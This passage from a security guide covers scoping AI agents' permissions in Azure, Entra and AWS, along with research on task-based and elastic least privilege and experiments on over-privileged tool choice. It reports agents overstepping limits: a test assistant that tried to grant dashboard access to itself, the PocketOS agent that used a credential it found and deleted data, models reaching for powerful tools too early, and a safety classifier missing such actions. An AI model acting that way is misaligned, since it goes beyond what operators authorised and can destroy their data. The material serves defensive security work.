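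The same guide describes five levels of maturity and places reviews with dated, documented sign-off at the highest. The sign-off itself needs no advanced tools, so a small team can keep a record like the one for the contract agent in a spreadsheet. The next reviewer can then see which permissions are new and which gaps are still open.

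## How to bring permissions down to the documented purpose

The contract agent has 58 pairs of excess permission, which an operator could try to remove in several ways. The table shows the result of applying each method separately to the agent's 20 containers and three tools.

| Change | Pairs the credential allows | Pairs in E | Excess pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| New identity with the same roles | 80 | 60 | 58 |
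| Same role, but only on `contracts` | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Storage Blob Data Reader on the same four accounts | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| No write tool | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Storage Blob Data Reader, only on `contracts` | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the last row matches the documented purpose. To achieve that match, the operator also has to remove the agent from the legal-automation group, because Azure would otherwise add the group's roles to the new role.

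### What each remedy leaves in place

Giving each agent its own identity reduces permissions only if someone also splits the roles between those identities. Even without that, separate identities let the log show which agent acted and let an operator disable one agent without stopping the others. Microsoft's *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks* recommends one identity per agent because an attacker who takes over a shared account gets the combined permissions of every agent that uses it.

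All unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity. When an operator publishes an agent, Foundry gives it a new identity with none of the shared identity's Azure roles, so tool calls that worked during development fail until somebody assigns roles to the new identity. An operator who copies the old roles also restores their excess permissions.

Limiting a role to fewer resources protects the rest, but it doesn't remove unneeded operations on the resources the role still covers. In Microsoft's training example, a report-writing agent has the Storage Blob Data Contributor role only on the container for finished reports. It can't read the customers' code in another container, but it could delete earlier reports because the role includes deletion.

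In its July guidance, Microsoft (2026) advises using different roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making repairs. Separate credentials for reading and writing achieve little if the program can use both at any time, because its effective permissions then include everything either credential allows. The program must be unable to use the write credential until a person or another system releases it.

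Microsoft suggests temporary elevation, in which an agent keeps the same identity and receives a stronger role only while a particular workflow needs it. If the contract agent needed 20 minutes a day to file signed contracts, it would have write access for about 1.4% of the day. It could still do a great deal of harm in that time, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If the agent can activate the role without anyone's approval, the stronger permissions count as part of its effective permissions all day. Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

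Removing the write tool takes 20 pairs out of E but does not change what the credential allows. Removing the tool is still worthwhile after narrowing the role, because otherwise the agent may keep attempting writes that are refused, until an administrator adds the "missing" permission.

None of these changes affects a credential that nobody knew about. The PocketOS agent could have used the token it found until somebody revoked it or moved it out of the agent's reach.

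### Controlled code and ready-made assistants

The available remedies depend on who controls the program. AWS calls an agent "code-controlled" if the operator can change the code of the agent and its MCP client, and "configuration-bound" if the operator can change only the settings of a ready-made product.

| Limit | Code the operator controls | Ready-made assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow role | The operator sets it when deploying the agent | The developer selects it in a configuration file |
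| Session policy for each tool | Available | Unavailable in the assistant itself |
| Permissions boundary | Available | Available, preferably on a role used only by agents |
| Service control policy | Available | Available |
| Rules based on AWS's context keys | Available for AWS-managed MCP servers | Available for AWS-managed MCP servers |

A company can write its own code to obtain separate credentials for each MCP server its agent uses. AWS recommends using the agent's execution role for basic needs such as writing logs, and sessions with narrower permissions for customer data. AWS's sample code requests 3,600-second sessions, so a credential obtained for one brief read would stay valid for up to an hour.

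A company that uses an assistant such as Kiro or Claude Code has to set the limits before the assistant starts. The company can create agent roles with boundaries, but a developer may enter her own administrator role in the configuration file instead, and the boundary will then have no effect. AWS's context keys would still apply to requests her agent makes through AWS-managed servers. The company can also change the code of a server it runs itself so that the server always switches to a role the company has chosen. Neither the context keys nor the code change covers the agent's shell commands.

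### Entra's restrictions on agent identities

Microsoft Entra prevents even administrators from assigning certain roles and permissions to agent identities. Microsoft publishes lists of what it blocks and allows, and says these lists will change over time.

| Kind of access | Examples that Entra blocks | Examples that Entra allows |
|---|---|---|
| Roles in the company's directory | Global Administrator, User Administrator, any custom role | Directory Readers, Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator |
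| Microsoft Graph permissions | `User.ReadWrite.All`, `Application.ReadWrite.All` | `User.Read.All`, `Mail.Read` |

Microsoft describes the allowed directory roles as lower-privileged, but some are powerful. Exchange Administrator, for example, manages a company's email system.

In tests published in May 2026, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six Graph permissions that the firm considers dangerous. One of the six, `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, lets an agent add credentials to applications, even though Entra blocks the similar `Application.ReadWrite.All`.

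Compass Security found no restrictions on Azure roles and was able to make an agent identity an Owner. Entra's restrictions would therefore not remove any of the contract agent's excess permissions, because they all come from an Azure role.

An administrator can also grant Graph permissions through an agent blueprint, and every agent created from it inherits them. According to Compass Security, these inherited permissions do not appear on the agent identity. An operator who removes every permission listed there may therefore leave some access in place.

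Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for allowing sign-ins and token requests, restricts agents only if somebody writes a policy for them. Microsoft warns that without one, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity. Some agents also have a user account, which needs its own policy.

### Fixed roles and permission for each task

The contract agent always does the same work, so a fixed role with two pairs is enough. An agent with varied work is harder to restrict. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. A narrower token would suit this task but might prevent the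 next one, such as repairing code.

The alternative is to grant permission for each task. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test assistant that was meant to file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant access itself. Vuppala would let such an agent submit one request for one dashboard, with permission that expires if unused. If the agent tried to grant access directly, the application would refuse, however urgent the reason.

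Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can choose permissions for each task. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 office tasks from an invented company, and tested it on another 100. From each task's description, the model predicted which of 15 permissions the agent would need. Noyan compared the results with an agent that held all 15, giving riskier permissions more weight:

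- Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions.
- Fixed limits combined with the model's predictions removed 84.4%.

The model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as reductions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan tested for comparison, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance of withholding necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks with precision of at least 0.90.

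Noyan warns that the model that grants permissions will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about prompts. A fixed limit on what any task can be granted, as in Noyan's design, at least keeps such a mistake within the permissions of the department's role.

Even a perfect system might have no single right answer, because a task may be possible with either of two permissions, each of which allows something the other does not. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), this happens for 29.8–33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of Google ones. The system or its designer then has to decide which unnecessary access matters less.

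Asking a person each time avoids some of these errors but can lead to approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who nearly always clicks "approve" may stop reading them. Anthropic has also built a classifier that reduces the number of prompts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 selected actions in which an agent had overstepped.

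### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within a range its owner sets. Borrowing uses a budget that refills gradually. A separate program issues the credentials and revokes the extra permissions when the time or budget runs out.

Unusually, the proposal gives the agent's planner, typically a language model, the price of each choice before it acts. The planner also receives the current cost of its unused permissions and can return them early. If the issuer refuses a request, it gives the reason and any cheaper alternative.

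The cost per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

Each w measures how powerful a borrowed permission is, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for permissions requested after a burst of other requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as having untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out or change something outside all at once.

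Suppose a coding agent has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input and set s to 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the code then uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write to the public repository would add an outside channel and raise s to 3, so borrowing both permissions would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. In a simulated repair, the agent borrows read permission for six minutes, then both permissions for another six, and uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the later request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

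The issuer never grants the full forbidden combination, whatever the budget. It also records what the agent had access to earlier in the session, so the agent can't read private data, give up that permission and then publish what it read. This would address leaks like the one in the GitHub demonstration more directly than a narrower write permission. Like Zhu and Wang's broker, the issuer can guarantee this only for credentials that pass through it.

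The paper contains a simulation with illustrative numbers but no experiment with a language model. It leaves open whether a planner would respond to the prices.

### Experiments on agents' choice of tools

An agent that prefers weaker tools may do less harm, but its effective permissions stay the same. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this preference in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

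Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Failures made it more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, and one model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. *FORTIS* (2026), which tested agents on email, online shopping and file tasks, also found substantial over-privilege.

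In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

- no extra information
- an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure
- a label on each tool, with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10
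- both the instruction and the labels
- an irrelevant label that gave the tool's typical response time

The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool too early, and how often it completed the task without one. All figures are percentages of scenarios.

| Model | Too early: no information | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Completed without a powerful tool: no information | Completed without a powerful tool: both |
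|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
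| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model except Claude, which rarely used them early anyway. Irrelevant labels did not clearly reduce it in any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

For most models, however, labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its use of them after trying all three ordinary tools rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario where this model had to publish an article, it tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one when it had only the labels. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

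The effect on task completion, counting success with any tool, varied by model. Labels alone lowered completion by 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.8 for GPT-5.2, changed it by less than three points for Kimi and Qwen3.5-397B, and raised it by 10.3 for DeepSeek. Adding the instruction to the labels left Kimi and Qwen3.5-397B about five points below their original rates. Llama's completion fell from 82.0% to 45.2% with labels alone, partly because it often called tools that did not exist. Claude completed 19.9% of tasks without labels because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping counted as a failure in the experiment, though an operator might prefer it.

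The labels may have worked better than they would in a real deployment, because their costs separated ordinary tools from powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two of the Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. They ran each condition only once, with simulated tools. The labels also showed fixed costs. The elastic proposal calls for prices that depend on what the agent already holds, backed by an enforced budget, and neither feature has been tested yet.
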